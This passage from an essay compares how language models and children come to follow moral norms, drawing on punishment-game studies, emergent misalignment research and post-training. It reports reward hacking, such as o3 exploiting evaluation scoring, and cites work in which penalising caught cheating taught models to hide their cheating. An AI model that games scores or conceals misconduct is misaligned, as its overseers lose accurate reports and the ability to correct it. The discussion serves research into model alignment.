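A model that had lost the concept of harm could hardly do that. A model trained to give wrong answers may also answer wrongly when asked whether it is good or evil, but it has to know the right answer to avoid it consistently. When Vaugrante and colleagues offered the trivia models a choice between aligned and misaligned intentions, the models scored 0.92 for harmful choices, whereas guessing would give about 0.5.

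The trivia models' answers to a questionnaire on moral values changed too. Respondents rate how well statements describe their own opinions, so the answers show what values the models profess, not what they know about other people's values. To test that knowledge directly, researchers could have a model estimate Americans' ratings of the 555 everyday scenarios before and after the bad training. If the estimates stayed accurate while the model's conduct got worse, knowledge and conduct would be more clearly separated than in any of the clinical cases.

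### Paying to punish

Researchers have also tested whether models enforce norms, using economic games like those Fehr and Gächter ran with people. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran each of six games 100 times per model. They compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model contributed to a common fund, punished a player who had wronged it, and punished one who had wronged somebody else.

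| Model | Contributed | Punished a wrong to itself | Punished a wrong to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2 | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 79 | 100 |

In every model family that Li and Shirado tested, reasoning models contributed less than non-reasoning ones, but reasoning had mixed effects on punishment. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed but always punished on behalf of others. Sripada and Stich propose that a single stored rule motivates both behaviors in people, and we would not expect this pattern if the same were true of the model. However, the games don't test exactly the same norm, and a model may have learned separately how people play each one.

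In the game in *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), an observer with 10 points sees someone divide 30 points with another player. The observer can then reduce the divider's earnings to zero, for a price that varies by round from 0 to 9 points. People punished more often when the split was less fair and less often when the price was higher. The four models punished more often than people did and were less deterred by a higher price. They punished a split of 16 to 14 almost as often as one of 20 to 10. GPT-3.5 punished more as the price rose.

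People punished more when they were first asked to report their emotions, and the effect was even larger in three of the four models. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use something like emotion to guide their decisions. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require emotion, is that a model that has just written a strongly negative rating may tend to continue with a decision that matches it.

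A more basic problem is that the points are worth nothing to a model. Fehr and Gächter's players gave up money, whereas a model that gives up 9 points loses only a number in its prompt. Its decision to punish is therefore closer to expressing disapproval than to making a sacrifice to enforce a norm. Researchers could make the sacrifice more meaningful by having the model give up something its training has taught it to pursue. For instance, they could let a model report another agent's cheating only by lowering its own score on a task.

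In these games, the models could punish only the wrongdoer. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gave models a choice of targets in a repeated game with a common fund. They tended to punish the players who contributed most, though a larger, 32-billion-parameter model leaned towards punishing those who contributed least. People sometimes punish generous players in revenge, but where this pattern was strongest, it appeared in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Allowing punishment lowered contributions slightly instead of sustaining them. So a model that is willing to punish does not enforce a norm if it punishes the players who follow it.

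In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), agents built on a language model also punished 16 percentage points less often in private than in public. The paper attributes this difference to reputation and the remaining punishment to intrinsic motives. But the agents were designed to reproduce human behaviour, and the underlying model was presumably trained on text showing that people care about their reputations. The result may therefore reflect what the model has learned about people's motives more than any motive of its own.

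### Post-training as a kind of social reward

Post-training rewards a model for approved answers, much as adults' smiles reward the Victorian child in Heyes's example for standing up. Although no part of this process is specific to norms, the resulting assistants ordinarily refuse to blackmail people.

Approval can also encourage behavior nobody intended. MIRI recounts that an OpenAI reward model, which scores answers during training, gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it learned to mention them, and their answers then helped to train new models, until several models habitually brought up creatures. A child might develop a similar habit if an adult laughs every time he says a rude word.

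But smiles reward a child only if the child already likes them, whereas post-training adjusts the network directly and doesn't require an existing desire for approval. A child also learns what a norm is while getting approval for following it, whereas a model has usually learned the norm in pretraining, before anyone rewards it for good conduct. That may be why so little further training can make a model's conduct depart from the norms it knows.

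Much of post-training also rewards success instead of approved conduct. METR points out that its programming tasks are probably more like the settings where developers train models to get high scores than the ones where they train them to follow users' wishes. Training an assistant this way is a little like raising a boy whose parents praise his manners at home while his football coach rewards only goals. He may well be polite at dinner and foul people on the pitch. METR thinks that training for compliance in more varied settings might be enough to stop models from exploiting scores, but it isn't confident.

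Punishing a model for the cheating that developers catch may teach it to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. METR cites OpenAI work in which training a model not to exploit a task sometimes had this effect. Parents who punish only the lies they discover may likewise teach a child to hide lies better.

Post-training also complicates Sripada and Stich's criterion. METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores in its evaluations, so o3 had nothing to gain by exploiting the scoring. We wouldn't conclude from this that o3 valued cheating for its own sake, since its earlier training explains the behaviour. Similarly, a model that follows a norm without any present reward may just be showing the effects of past approval. In a simple version of Heyes's account, a child's pleasure in standing fades if the smiles stop, but a model's training no longer changes after release, so a lack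 of reward in later conversations doesn't make it less polite.

A nativist could argue that models break norms so readily under pressure because they lack the intrinsic motive that people inherit. Heyes could reply that a model's training is a poor substitute for childhood, in which the same people watch a child eat, play, share and lose at games for years. Developers could test her reply by giving two models the same total amount of approval for good conduct, one only in conversation and the other across conversation, programming, office work and games. They would then put both models in an unfamiliar setting where breaking a norm would help them reach a goal and nobody seemed to be watching. If the second model followed the norm for much longer than the first, the range of its social rewards would explain at least part of the difference, without any inherited motive.
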